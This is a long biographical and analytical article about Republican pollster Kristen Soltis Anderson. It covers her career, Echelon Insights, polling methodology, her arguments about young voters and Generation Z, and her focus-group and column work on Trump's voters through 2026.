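# Kristen Soltis Anderson: Republican pollster, co-founder of Echelon Insights and commentator

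## Education, the Winston Group and the founding of Echelon Insights

Kristen Soltis Anderson (born 1984) is an American pollster who works for Republican candidates, companies and nonprofits. She is a founding partner of the research firm Echelon Insights. Her best-known argument, made at length in *The Selfie Vote* (2015), is that her party has to win over younger voters. According to her website, she is also a contributing writer for The New York Times' opinion section, has an on-air role at CNN and publishes a newsletter. Her firm has polled Americans on artificial intelligence since 2023.

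### From Florida to the Winston Group

Anderson grew up in Orlando and earned a BA in political science from the University of Florida in 2005. As a junior, she interned in the finance department of the National Republican Congressional Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the House of Representatives. As a senior, she interned at the Winston Group, a polling and strategy firm in Washington, D.C., which hired her full time after graduation. She stayed until 2014. While working there, she earned a master's degree in government from Johns Hopkins University in 2009, with a thesis on young voters.

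The Winston Group was close to the Republican leadership. Its president, David Winston, had been director of planning for House Speaker Newt Gingrich. According to *David Winston*, a short Columbia University profile, he went on to advise Republican leaders in both chambers for 15 years, and large companies on strategy and reputation. Anderson became the firm's director of policy research, according to an early profile by Independent Women, a conservative women's group, which also mentions her article in the journal *American Politics Research*. She finished as a vice president. Harvard's Institute of Politics (2014) already described her as a former vice president of the firm and a co-founder of Echelon when it named her a resident fellow on July 30, 2014.

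### What a partisan pollster does

A partisan pollster is a survey researcher who works for one party's candidates and causes, and often for companies and nonprofits too. Candidates, party committees and political action committees (groups that raise money to influence elections) pay for the political work. According to the Center for Public Integrity, another Republican firm, Public Opinion Strategies, took in more than $4.5 million for campaign services in the 2004 elections, and the congressional committee where Anderson interned paid it more than $2.3 million. Campaigns made up only about half of the firm's work.

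Most of these surveys stay private. According to Leah Askarinam's *In defense of internal polling* (2024), nearly every credible campaign for Congress or statewide office commissions its own polls. The campaign owns the data and decides whether to share them. News organizations and universities pay for most published polls, which tend to measure who is ahead and what voters think of the president. A private poll is meant to help the client make decisions, such as which message to use or where to advertise next week. Anderson made a similar distinction in *Movers and Shakers*, a Campaigns & Elections interview from before the 2010 midterms. She said public pollsters want "the eyeballs," while her firm wanted both eyeballs and answers that could shape a strategy.

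Campaigns release private polls when it suits them, to impress donors or push a rival out of the race, so their numbers deserve skepticism. In October 2024, the election forecaster Nate Silver wrote in *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"* that released presidential polls lean about 3 points toward the candidate's side on average, and a bit more for lower offices. Washington Monthly (2026) gives two examples from August 2026. Surveys tied to Abdul El-Sayed's campaign forecast a double-digit win in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, but he won by one point. In Hawaii, a challenger's internal poll that leaked two days before a House primary had him 7 points ahead, but he lost by 21.

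Pollsters may not be much at fault for this. Natalie Jackson, who works with a Democratic polling firm, told Askarinam that pollsters conduct every poll to be accurate, and that strategy comes in when a campaign picks one to release. The analyst Nathan Gonzales went further, saying that partisan pollsters have more to lose from bad numbers than some public pollsters do, because clients spend millions of dollars based on them. Silver is less charitable, since campaign staff like to keep the boss happy. Mitt Romney's private polls from 2012 leaned his way by almost 5 points on average, more than that year's public polls did. A reporter saw the private polls only after the election, so selective release is a poor explanation for the gap.

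Silver also explains why a campaign can tolerate such an error. If every state poll overstates the candidate's standing by 5 points, the states still rank in the same order and the campaign still advertises in the same places, though a forecast based on those polls would be bad.

### Reading the results

Pollsters deliver results in two standard forms. The topline lists the questions with the overall percentage for each answer. The crosstabs are tables that break the answers down by group, such as age or party.

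Anderson used the 1994 and 2006 elections to show Campaigns & Elections what crosstabs add. Republicans made up 34% of voters in 1994, a strong year for the party, and 36% in 2006, a bad one, and both times they backed their party's candidates 91 to 8. Independents went from favoring Republican candidates by 14 points to opposing them by 18. A party that saw only the topline might conclude that its own voters had stayed home. Anderson concluded that turning out the base mattered less than many consultants claimed. But she saw little use in crosstabs in bulk, saying that a client who could not pick out the five or six numbers that mattered had "just a heavy binder."

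The margin of error is the range within which chance in drawing the sample is likely to have moved a result, usually at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the formula is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number interviewed. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters usually quote that case. Take a sample of 1,022 people. Dividing 0.25 by 1,022 gives about 0.000245, the square root of that is about 0.0156, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0307, or about 3.1 percentage points. A result of 50% is therefore compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 47% to 53%.

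Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many interviews. Anderson said many campaigns bought 300 interviews for a congressional district because that was all they could afford, while her firm pushed for 400. By the formula, the extra hundred cut the margin from 5.7 points to 4.9. Small samples are a bigger problem for subgroups. The Winston Group was then studying supporters of the Tea Party, the anti-spending protest movement of the time, who made up about 17% of its respondents. In one survey of 1,000, that is 170 people, with a margin of about 7.5 points. The firm pooled three monthly surveys, which would bring the group to roughly 510 people and the margin down to 4.3 points.

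All of this covers only chance. The Pew Research Center cites studies in which the average real error of a poll estimate was closer to 6 points than 3. Part of the difference comes from who answers and part from the pollster's guess about who will vote, and the margin of error measures neither. Washington Monthly reported that after the Michigan primary, Adam Carlson, who had polled for a committee supporting El-Sayed, acknowledged that his turnout model had too few older, low-income and rural voters.

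The phrasing of a question can also change people's answers. Other pollsters had asked people whether they supported the Tea Party or sympathized with it. The Winston Group asked a blunter yes-or-no question because it wanted to count only the firmly committed, so its 17% is not comparable with the other pollsters' figures.

A focus group is a moderated discussion among about ten people. Researchers use it to hear the reasons behind a view, but it can't measure how common the view is. An omnibus survey is a regular poll in which one sample answers questions on many subjects. This spreads the cost of the interviews and lets a firm repeat a question over the years.

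### Echelon Insights

In that 2010 interview, Anderson said she was "very concerned" about what her job would look like in ten years. She expected online surveys to replace landline interviews. The Winston Group had already tested a questionnaire on an online panel while interviewers surveyed people by phone. The two sets of answers agreed after minor weighting, which adjusts results so that each group counts in proportion to its real size. Echelon Insights now says it was founded out of a similar worry, because accurate polling was getting harder while new technology was opening other ways to do research.

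Patrick Ruffini, her co-founder, came from digital campaigning. He had worked on George W. Bush's 2004 re-election, held senior roles at the Republican National Committee and then led Engage, a digital strategy firm, according to the Echelon Insights profile *Patrick Ruffini*. He also wrote *Party of the People*, a book on the Republican Party's growing multiracial and populist support. Anderson brought nine years of experience with surveys and focus groups, and she specialized in young voters.

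In June 2014 Eric Cantor, the Republican House majority leader, lost his primary in Virginia by 11 points after his campaign had released a poll showing him 34 points ahead. In Campaigns & Elections' *New Firm Focus* that August, Ruffini said the founders had been planning the firm for months before the defeat, which strengthened their case. He thought the larger failure was that hardly anyone had polled late enough to detect the challenger's rise, and nobody had looked at other signals such as search traffic. He wanted to combine polls with donor records, social media and search volume so that a campaign might notice a shift before it appeared in a survey.

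Ruffini did not think social media was more accurate than polls, which he said were right far more often than wrong. He called the benefit of combining the data "our theory," which was fair, since he named no race in which the method had predicted an upset.

He also expected the firm to work more with corporations than with campaigns, so that it would depend less on the election calendar. The clients it has named since fit that plan. The *Polling* page of Kristen Soltis Anderson's website lists the Walton Family Foundation, Spotify and the Aspen Institute, and Echelon Insights also names The New York Times and PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association. The firm still has a political leaning, and one of its job advertisements uses the phrase "right-of-center." Its pitch to clients has changed little. When Echelon Insights (2019) announced a new head of data and analytics, Anderson argued that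 it "no longer makes sense" to buy opinion research from one firm and voter targeting from another.

Both founders advertise the firm's accuracy, citing high ratings from the election site FiveThirtyEight, including one for its work in the 2022 midterms. Those ratings are decent evidence that Echelon can find a representative set of voters. They are weaker evidence that its policy polls are accurate, because those polls can't be checked against election results.

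Echelon publishes a monthly national survey called the Verified Voter Omnibus. The June 2026 edition had 1,003 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 3.1 points if treated as a simple random sample.

### The political tribes

Echelon also uses its surveys to sort voters into what it calls political tribes. *America's Eight Political Tribes* describes the method and draws on a May 2024 survey of 1,500 likely voters, with extra interviews among likely Republican voters so that the firm could study them in detail. Respondents chose the statement they agreed with more from each of 26 opposing pairs, ten on social issues, ten on economic issues and six on trust in institutions. One pair contrasted the belief that most people can get ahead through hard work with the view that hard work guarantees nothing.

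The firm then ran a cluster analysis, a statistical procedure that groups people whose answers across all the questions are similar. A computer sorts the people, but with most such methods the analysts help decide how many groups to keep, and they always name the groups.

The questions about institutions distinguish groups that an ordinary left-right scale would have put close together. In the 2024 results, "MAGA Conservatives" and "Reagan Conservatives" were both on the right on social and economic issues, but they disagreed about free trade, NATO and whether to trust experts. Echelon also matched respondents to their voting histories, the kind of combined data Ruffini had promised ten years earlier. MAGA Conservatives made up 45% of the Trump voters who take part in Republican primaries, but only 21% of those who do not.

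The groups have since changed. Echelon Insights' *2026 Political Tribes* (2026) scores each voter from 0 to 100 on economic conservatism, social conservatism and anti-establishment feeling, and gives most of the eight clusters new names. The shares below come from the firm's *Political Tribes 2026* (2026), which compares June 2025 with June 2026.

| Tribe | 2025 | 2026 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
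| Loyal Left | 16% | 21% | Liberal on social and economic issues, mostly trusts institutions |
| Electability Democrats | 11% | 10% | Left-leaning, but against the left's least popular positions |
| American Institutionalists | 12% | 11% | Believe the system basically works |
| Young and Disillusioned | 10% | 9% | Distrust institutions, want a strong welfare state |
| Middle American Optimists | 14% | 11% | Centrist, confident that hard work pays |
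| New Republican Populists | 8% | 6% | Socially conservative, economically left-wing |
| Moderate Right | 11% | 13% | Right-leaning, but trust experts and favor free trade |
| Loyal Right | 17% | 18% | Conservative throughout, strongly anti-establishment |

The main result is that the Loyal Left rose from 16% to 21%, making it the largest tribe. If the 2025 sample was also about 1,000 people, chance alone could produce a change of up to roughly 3.4 points, so the 5-point rise is probably real. The shifts of one or two points elsewhere in the table could easily be noise. The firm's other claim, that the center is shrinking, has more support when the groups are combined, as the five tribes from Electability Democrats to New Republican Populists fell from a total of 55% to 47%.

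Echelon weighted the 2025 survey to match the voters of the 2024 presidential election and the 2026 survey to match a likely midterm electorate. Committed partisans are more likely to vote in midterms, so the new weights alone could make both ends look bigger. The firm says its findings hold under the old weights, but it did not publish the reweighted shares.

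## Her argument that Republicans must win over young voters

Anderson was arguing that Republicans must win over young voters five years before she co-founded Echelon Insights. Her argument starts with Millennials, born from about 1981 to 1996, who leaned heavily Democratic when they began voting. She holds that people's first elections shape how they vote for decades, and that fewer people now take the usual routes into conservatism, such as marriage and regular churchgoing. Republicans therefore can't, she argues, rely on young people to join them as they age.

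### The thesis and the Pollster.com posts

Her master's thesis on young voters won "Best Thesis" honors at Johns Hopkins, according to her Conservative Book Club profile. In spring 2009 she presented the research in a series of posts on Pollster.com, a polling site whose archive is now at HuffPost. She wanted to work out what had gone wrong for her party.

She compared exit polls going back to 1972. In 2008, 45% of voters under 30 called themselves Democrats and 27% Republicans, a gap of 18 points, compared with 7 points in the whole electorate. Young voters had turned away from Republicans once before, after Watergate, but in 1976 they mostly became independents, and older voters moved in much the same way.

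Anderson used party identification data to dispute two comforting explanations for Republicans' weakness among young voters. The first was that Barack Obama's appeal had caused it. She showed in HuffPost that in the 2006 midterms, before Obama was a serious contender, Democrats already led in party identification by 12 points among young voters and by only 2 among all voters. The second was that people start out as Democrats and become Republicans with age. If that were so, young voters in every era should be more Democratic than older ones, but for most of the period from 1984 to 2004 they weren't. In 2004, the Democratic lead among young voters was just 2 points.

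This is a good argument against the idea that youth itself makes people Democrats. It can't show that people who start out as Democrats stay that way, because each exit poll samples different voters. To support that claim, she borrowed a rule of thumb from the Republicans she was criticizing, that anyone who votes for a party twice will stay with it for life. She wrote that because the shift began in 2006, it might already be too late for Republicans to win over many voters.

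James Carville, Bill Clinton's former strategist, mentioned her findings in 2010, and television invitations followed. Carville had drawn a much bolder conclusion from the same trend in a book forecasting 40 more years of Democratic victories, based on support from under-30s and nonwhite voters. Political Wire's *What James Carville Got Wrong* (2025) quotes him calling that forecast perhaps the biggest mistake he ever made.

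### Crossroads Generation and the College Republican report

In 2012 Anderson became a communications adviser to Crossroads Generation, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Three Republican organizations gave it $250,000 each, according to the Center for Public Integrity. It planned to spend $50,000 on online ads aimed at young swing voters in eight states. In the Washington Examiner's *Super PAC working to turn Millennials Republican*, she said the goal was "to bring my generation around to conservative policies" and not just to win votes that year. The Nation's *Karl Rove Targets Youth With Negative Ads* criticized the group for attacking Obama's health care law without offering an alternative. Anderson replied that the group wanted young people to hear both why Obama's policies had let them down and how Republicans could do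 better.

Obama's lead among voters under 30 shrank from 34 points in 2008 to 23 in 2012, according to exit polls that Killough (2013) cites in *Young voters stereotype Republicans*. The $50,000 of advertising probably explains little of that drop. The lead was still worth about 5 million votes in 2012, while Mitt Romney won the over-30s by about 2 million, so he would have won the popular vote without the younger voters. Alex Smith, who chaired the College Republican National Committee, went further and told NPR (2013) that Romney would have been president if voting began at 30.

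Smith was promoting *Grand Old Party for a Brand New Generation*, the 95-page report that Anderson wrote for the committee after the defeat. It draws on two national surveys, each of 800 registered voters aged 18 to 29, and on six focus groups that included Hispanic voters, single women and struggling young men. A reporter who watched her work with such groups, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said that when she put the parties' names on a whiteboard, every group called Democrats open-minded and Republicans rigid.

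The report's most useful finding was that respondents' disappointment with Democrats on the economy had not turned into trust in Republicans. Only 22% thought Obama's policies had made it easier for young people to get a job, yet Democrats led by 16 points on handling the economy and jobs. Anderson blamed a Republican message about tax cuts and business owners that offered little to people who had just started work. According to CBS News' *College Republicans*, 54% of respondents wanted higher taxes on the wealthy and 3% wanted the opposite. On same-sex marriage, 44% wanted it legal everywhere, 26% would have left it to the states and 30% wanted marriage kept to a man and a woman. A quarter said they would not vote for a candidate who opposed same-sex marriage. The report's advice on abortion was to keep the debate separate from contraception and rape, without changing the party's position.

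Gillespie (2013), in *GOP: Go Young or Go Home!*, read the results as a case for libertarianism. He pointed out that 82% were ready for tough choices on spending and 72% wanted to cut the size of government "because it is simply too big." The wording of that last question included a reason to agree. In 2010, the Pew Research Center asked a more balanced question, whether government should do more to solve problems or was doing too much, and about 53% of Millennials wanted it to do more. By early 2019, the figure was about two-thirds. Anderson never fully shared Gillespie's reading, and by then she had concluded that most young voters were not free marketeers.

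### The Selfie Vote

HarperCollins published *The Selfie Vote: Where Millennials Are Leading America (And How Republicans Can Keep Up)* in July 2015. Anderson first argues that the age gap in voting was new. She told The Georgetown Dish that as recently as 2000, George W. Bush and Al Gore had roughly split both young and elderly voters.

Most of the book is about how Millennials live. *The kids are not all right*, a review in The Week by the conservative Michael Brendan Dougherty, repeats several of its figures. Among Millennials aged 18 to 29, 26% were married, compared with 36% of Generation X, 48% of Baby Boomers and 65% of the generation before them at the same age. Romney had won married voters by 14 points but took only 35% of unmarried voters. Millennials prayed at least as often as Generation X had, but fewer of them belonged to a church. They were also more diverse, and fewer than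 half of the babies born in 2012 and 2013 were white and non-Hispanic. Millennials faced debt and unstable careers. A study by the bank UBS found them the most cautious of all investors, many having watched their parents lose savings and homes. Campaigns relied on television ads and door-to-door canvassing, which often missed them.

In a talk at Harvard's Shorenstein Center that October, Anderson said that how people think about politics when they first take part "echoes throughout the rest of the decades of their lives." She also argued that the ordinary milestones of adulthood would not undo Millennials' first impressions, because they were reaching those milestones late or never.

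Married people vote more Republican, but this may be partly because conservatives are more likely to marry. To the extent that is true, a fall in the marriage rate would not reduce the number of conservatives, and the party would lose fewer votes than the 2012 gap suggests.

According to *How Republicans Can Win Millennial Voters* (Berenson, 2015), Anderson advised Republicans to praise families for taking care of each other without defining what counts as a family. She wanted them to present deregulation as help for start-ups, promote online courses as a cheaper alternative to college, campaign in minority neighborhoods and use Snapchat. In her book, she also urges the party to stop campaigning against homosexuality and marijuana, imprison fewer people and keep the parts of Obama's health law that free workers from depending on an employer for insurance. She thought Jeb Bush and Marco Rubio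 had the most promising messages of the 2016 candidates.

Dougherty liked the policy ideas, but the book left him more worried about a generation with so few ties to any institution than about the Republican Party. He thought such voters might turn against the whole political order. Lehmann, writing from the left in *If the GOP Wants To Attract Young People, Maybe It Should Stop Screwing Them Over*, dismissed her economics as "Let them eat innovation." He called some of her recommendations astute but said she could not explain how a party shaped by the Tea Party would adopt them.

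Lehmann was right about the party, and Anderson nearly conceded the point about economics. In October 2017 she said on Conversations with Bill Kristol (2017) that making government a little more efficient was "not an insanely compelling message" compared with Bernie Sanders's promise of a revolution. She still thought its core ideas could work.

### Do early leanings last?

The rest of Anderson's argument depends on whether a generation stays with the party it first supports. The oldest Millennials are the best evidence that it does. In Conversations with Bill Kristol's *Kristen Soltis Anderson II* (2019), Anderson said they had voted against Republicans by 20-some points in both the 2006 and 2018 midterms. By 2018 they were in their mid-30s, with mortgages and children, and she said winning them back "would take a miracle."

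The November 2026 midterms extend that record. CIRCLE, a Tufts University center that studies young people's politics, reports in *Youth Voter Turnout Second-Highest for a Midterm Election in Last 30 Years* (2026) that 56% of voters aged 30 to 44 chose a Democrat for the House of Representatives. That age group is now almost entirely Millennial. Obama won 60% of the under-30s in 2012, and most of those voters are in the group today, so there is little sign that they have become Republicans. But they differ less from older voters than they did in 2012, when they outvoted elders who preferred Romney. In 2026, 51% to 53% of voters over 45 also chose Democrats, a gap of only 3 to 5 points. One strong Democratic year is also a weak test of loyalty to the party.

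Voters do not always stay with the party they first supported. Those born between 1956 and 1976, many of whom came of age under Ronald Reagan, still leaned Republican by 47% to 44% in 2004. Four years later they leaned Democratic by 51% to 39%, according to the Pew Research Center. Among millennials, the Democratic lead in party identification fell from 32 points in 2008 to 14 by the end of 2009, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Democrats' Edge Among Millennials Slips* (2010). That drop came during a recession and within a year of Obama's inauguration, too quickly for aging to explain much of it. Gallup then found little change among under-30s between 2010 and 2014.

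Events can shift a generation's politics a long way within a couple of years, in either direction. A milder leaning seems to last, but a bad president or a bad economy can outweigh it. Anderson's rule that two votes lock people into a party is therefore too strong, as is the old Republican hope that young voters will turn Republican once they have a mortgage.

### Trump's victories

The national exit poll, which Edison Research now conducts for the television networks, gives a consistent record of how 18- to 29-year-olds have voted in presidential elections.

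| Election | Democrat | Republican | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60% | 37% | 23 points |
| 2016 | 55% | 36% | 19 points |
| 2020 | 60% | 36% | 24 points |
| 2024 | 54% | 43% | 11 points |

In her 2015 Harvard talk, Anderson said Republicans "simply must do better" with Millennials to win a presidential election. The next year's election showed she was wrong about what a Republican needed to win. Donald Trump won with a slightly smaller share of voters under 30 than Mitt Romney had received when he lost in 2012. The Democratic lead among young voters narrowed only because more of them voted for minor candidates.

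*The Selfie Vote* does not name Trump, because Anderson finished the manuscript before he mattered to the race. In 2017 she told Kristol that Trump's victory had persuaded Republicans to stop worrying about young voters, but that he had made the problem worse by relying on voters who were a shrinking part of the country. On this view, the 2016 result only delayed the party's losses. The argument is reasonable, but it is hard to disprove because it sets no date by which those losses should occur. She has been franker than most forecasters about who bears the consequences of being wrong, saying in 2019 that no one in politics has a job that depends on winning in 2028.

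The 2024 election fit her argument less well, because Trump gained among young voters without taking her advice on tone or social issues. In another large survey, AP VoteCast, Kamala Harris led among young voters by only 4 points. Young men in the survey backed Trump by 56% to 42%, and young Latino men backed him by 49% to 47%. In 2017 Anderson had called the party's differences with Millennials on social and cultural issues "irreconcilable." By 2024 most voters under 30 belonged to the next generation, but their views on those issues were no more conservative, and many voted for Trump anyway. Anderson had been right that Republicans needed to compete for young nonwhite voters, but wrong that they would have to change their tone and their approach to social issues to win more of them.

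Republicans had lost most of those gains by November 2026. CIRCLE, citing a survey by the research organization NORC, reports that voters under 30 chose Democratic House candidates by 66% to 31%. Young men went from favoring Republicans by 14 points to favoring Democrats by 22, and young Latino men backed Democrats by 65% to 28%. Although CIRCLE warns that different young people may have turned out and that a House vote is not the same as a vote for president, the swing is too big to dismiss.

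These swings look like a protest against whoever is president. In House elections, Democrats led among young voters by 11 points in 2014, under Obama, according to CIRCLE's *Election Night 2018* (2018). They led by 35 points in 2018, under Trump, and by 14 in 2024, under Joe Biden, before returning to 35 in 2026. But 2022 is an exception, because young voters favored Democrats by 63% to 35% while Biden was president, as The Fulcrum reported.

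Anderson has since moved toward an explanation that fits this record better than her book does. In 2019 she said she had become a strong believer in the theory of *Follow the Leader?*, a political scientist's book that finds people often pick a politician they like and then adopt that politician's positions. She was explaining why Republicans had changed their minds about Russia under Trump. If the theory also holds for young voters, the policy changes she recommended in 2015 would matter less than who proposed them.

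### Generation Z

In January 2019, Anderson used a new Pew study to reject some Republicans' hope that Generation Z, born from about 1997 to 2012, would rescue the party. About 70% of Generation Z wanted government to do more to solve problems, slightly more than among Millennials, and only about 30% approved of Trump. She thought the two generations were close on most subjects but pointed to differences on race and gender. Young Republicans were much more likely than older ones to think that Black Americans faced unequal treatment, and about a third of Generation Z knew someone who used gender-neutral pronouns.

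She repeated the warning in May 2020, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump In Big Trouble Amid Struggles with Seniors* (2020). She wrote that Generation Z tended to share many of the political views of its "elder brothers and sisters."

Her description of young voters' opinions has proved more accurate than the forecast that seemed to follow from it. In 2024, when Generation Z made up most of the under-30 vote, Democrats' lead in that age group was the narrowest of the last five presidential elections. Two years later, voters under 30 were 10 points more Democratic than Millennials. Personal finances may explain more of this than ideology. In CIRCLE's 2026 figures, 73% of young voters who said they were falling behind economically chose a Democrat, compared with 51% of those who said they were getting ahead. If those who were falling behind were voting against the party in power,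 they would be as much of a threat to a Democratic president as they were to Trump.

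## Columns, broadcasting, podcasts and focus groups

Anderson has explained Republican voters to the general public for most of her career while also working for clients. Her early work included two online shows, *The Week in Blog* for Bloggingheads.tv and *Wilshire & Washington* for Variety. By 2016, according to Advertising Week, she was an ABC News contributor, a Washington Examiner columnist and a co-host of *The Pollsters*. On that weekly podcast, she and the Democratic pollster Margie Omero discussed the latest polls.

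Two later speaker biographies help date the rest. NOIA, the offshore energy industry's trade association, published one after the 2020 election. The National Press Foundation has a newer one, which mentions a briefing she gave journalists in April 2026. They are better evidence of when she held a post than of when she started it.

| Outlet | Role | Known dates | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Beast | Columnist | Mid-2010s | Past |
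| ABC News | Contributor | 2016 | Past |
| *The Pollsters* | Co-host | 2016 | Past |
| Washington Examiner | Columnist | 2016 to after the 2020 election | Past |
| Fox News | Contributor | By the early 2020s | Past |
| *The Trendline* (SiriusXM) | Host | After the 2020 election | Past |
| *Codebook* | Newsletter author | 2023 to early 2024 | Apparently dormant |
| The New York Times | Focus group moderator, contributing Opinion writer | Groups since at least January 2022 | Current |
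| CNN | Political contributor | 2026 | Current |

Between December 2017 and April 2018, Anderson wrote a column for the Examiner about every two weeks, on subjects from tax reform to *The Silence of the Lambs*. Her newsletter, *Codebook*, had a similar range. Reletter, a newsletter directory, counts 31 issues, all free. The newest one it lists is about a Billy Joel song released in February 2024. Her firm started its own newsletter, *The Echelon Review*, in February 2026.

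### America in Focus

Each installment of *America in Focus*, a New York Times Opinion series, is a focus group, usually of eight to 13 people. Organizers look for people who fit a type of voter rather than drawing a random sample. Echelon Insights' list of groups it has run for the series includes 11 Biden voters with doubts about his re-election, nine women in Kansas a year after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, and 10 people who had voted for Trump twice but did not support him in 2024. Echelon advertises this kind of search as a specialty, though its list does not give details such as how many people it screened.

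Anderson moderates many of the groups. She asks open questions, follows up, and lets the participants respond to each other. Times editors sometimes ask questions too. Anderson occasionally reads a statement and asks for a show of hands from those who agree. The Times then publishes an edited transcript that identifies speakers by first name, along with details such as age, job and state.

In April 2022 the series published a focus group with eight conservative men. Seven raised their hands when Anderson asked whether they felt like strangers in their own country. According to NewsBusters' *NYT Opinion Editor* (2022), the session lasted 90 minutes, and the men talked a lot about crime and a "me, me, me" culture.

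The seven raised hands are very weak evidence of how many conservative men feel this way. Even if the eight men had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to nearly 100%. They were not a random sample, and people who agree to join a focus group tend to be more sociable and opinionated than average. Each man could also see the others' hands, and the men had no alternative statement, such as feeling at home in the country, which some of them might have chosen instead.

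The conversation was more useful than the count. Anderson was surprised by how often the men brought up bad driving as a sign of social decay. Few pollsters would have thought to ask about road manners in a survey on the state of the country, but now they could. The men also gave some idea of what they meant by "stranger," including worries about their physical safety and about speaking freely. A survey could then measure how common each worry is.

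Commentators often skip that step. The Week's *Why the Republican Party loves grumpy middle-aged men* went from the eight participants to a theory that male grievance would fuel the Republican Party "forever and ever." Columbia Political Review's *Is the Media Misusing Focus Groups?* objects to the practice more generally and names the series. It discusses a group of 12 men whom the Times assembled to find out why men favored Trump. The men wanted a fighter with common sense. The article calls this explanation a reasonable hypothesis, but only an anecdote without further research. It cites Robert Merton, a pioneer of the method, who warned against presenting such hypotheses as facts about large populations.

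The objection is right, and headlines such as "Why Are Liberal Women Hurting? We Asked 13 Gen Zers" encourage the mistake. NewsBusters, a conservative media watchdog, had a different complaint about the group of men. The Times editors wrote in their introduction that listening to the men made them worry for democracy, although nobody had claimed that the election was stolen. That criticism is more about the editors' framing than Anderson's questions, but most readers see the two together.

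Focus groups are especially easy to misread when their members are chosen for an opinion they share. Dickerson, writing about a Times group of 12 voters recruited because they regretted supporting Trump, warned against mistaking a sliver of a coalition for something larger. Anderson's columns on Trump's voters mostly avoid this problem because she relies on surveys to say how many people hold a view.

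### Why Republicans stayed with Trump, 2022 to 2024

After the 2022 midterms, Trump's hold on his party looked weak. In January 2023 Sarah Longwell, a Republican strategist who opposes him, published a poll in The Bulwark in which a large majority of Republican primary voters were ready to move on from him. Only 28% were firmly committed to him, though they said they would back him even if he ran as an independent. By that summer he was far ahead again, despite several criminal indictments.

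In a New York Times column in the summer of 2023, Anderson argued that Republicans had sensible reasons to doubt Trump's rivals, who were saying he would lose the general election. Republicans saw Joe Biden as "eminently beatable," according to The Washington Times (2023), and remembered experts saying in 2016 that Trump would never reach the White House. The Ringer's *What We Get Wrong When We Talk About Trump's Electability*, an August 2023 podcast episode with Anderson, summarizes her point more strongly, saying that most primary voters were enthusiastic about Trump and thought he had the best chance of beating Biden.

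Other pollsters' data supported her. In CBS News' *GOP primary voters still see Trump as best shot against Biden*, six in ten Republican primary voters said Trump would "definitely" beat Biden, and the figure held up after prosecutors unsealed federal charges against him. The Center for Politics at the University of Virginia cited a Monmouth University poll in which 63% of Republican voters thought Trump was probably the party's best chance of winning.

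But electability may not have mattered much to these voters. In a June 2023 poll reported by Michigan Public (2023), Republicans and Republican-leaning independents preferred a nominee who stood on conservative principles to one with the best chance of beating Biden, by 63% to 35%. Patrick Murray, who directed Monmouth's polling, called electability "meaningless to most Republican voters." If he was right, many Republicans may have thought Trump could win because they already liked him, and Anderson's reasons would be closer to a justification than a cause. Surveys taken at one moment can't show whether the liking or the belief came first. Most Republicans also saw no conflict between principles and electability, so asking them to choose reveals little about how they would have acted if they had come to think Trump would lose.

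Two other explanations don't depend on voters' views of electability. The Conversation argued that nothing lifted Trump more than the prosecutions, starting with the New York charges over falsified business records. Anderson's focus groups only partly support this. In August 2023, 11 Republicans from early-voting states were split on whether the indictments made them more or less likely to support him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Since 2022 Trump has rebounded steadily. What happened?* reported that some analysts thought his opponents had failed to unite behind one alternative in time. Longwell had warned of this a year earlier.

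Anderson rejected the idea behind that explanation. Before the primaries, Outside the Beltway quoted her as saying there was no anti-Trump majority in the party. The New Hampshire primary of January 2024 was close to a direct test of that claim, because Nikki Haley was by then Trump's only major opponent and independents could vote. Trump won by 54% to 43%. A united opposition might have done better if it had formed a year earlier, when his support was weaker, but by the time voting began there were too few anti-Trump voters to defeat him.

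The general election also made Republicans' confidence look reasonable. In 2023, Joe Zepecki, a Democratic strategist in Wisconsin, had asked where Trump would find voters he didn't have in 2020. Trump carried Wisconsin in 2024 with more votes than he had received there four years before. Biden had withdrawn from the race that July, so the claim that he was easy to beat went untested. Anderson's column explains well why the main argument of Trump's rivals failed, but it explains less convincingly why Republicans wanted Trump.

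### His voters in the second term

Her firm measures Trump's hold on the party by asking Republican voters whether they are primarily supporters of Trump or of the Republican Party, a question it has asked for about six years. Echelon Insights' *Friday Findings #1* reports that the share choosing Trump peaked at 63% in February 2025, just after he returned to office. In Echelon Insights' *June 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025), 55% chose Trump and 39% the party, among 428 Republicans and Republican-leaning voters. By February 2026, the two answers had been in a statistical tie for five months.

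Anderson wrote about this trend in a New York Times column in May 2026, arguing that commentators paid too much attention to Trump's most devoted followers and to the Republicans who had always opposed him. About half the party were what she called "normie" Republicans, who generally supported his presidency but put the party first and did not see themselves as part of his MAGA movement. She thought the danger for the party was that they would not vote in November.

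The Daily Beast's *Republican Pollster Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Normie’ Republican Problem* cites her figures showing that 62% of Trump-first Republicans were extremely motivated to vote, compared with 49% of party-first Republicans. They also show that winning the midterms was extremely important to 82% of Democrats, 57% of Republicans and 47% of party-first Republicans. The economy was part of the reason. According to Raw Story's *Republicans warned about 'powerful alarm bell' going off as Trump drags them*, 44% of all Republicans strongly approved of Trump's handling of it, but only 29% of the party-first group did. About a third of that group strongly supported the war with Iran.

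AlterNet's headline, *Half of all Republican voters are sick of Trump and MAGA*, goes well beyond these numbers. Voters can choose the party over Trump in a two-way question without disliking him, and 39% of Republicans chose the party in June 2025, when he was more popular. In Anderson's data, 91% of party-first Republicans still planned to vote for a Republican. The White House replied that Trump was the party's "unmatched motivator," but did not address her figures on motivation.

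Some of those figures also make the risk of abstention look smaller. Although only 49% of party-first Republicans were extremely motivated, 68% said they were extremely likely to vote.

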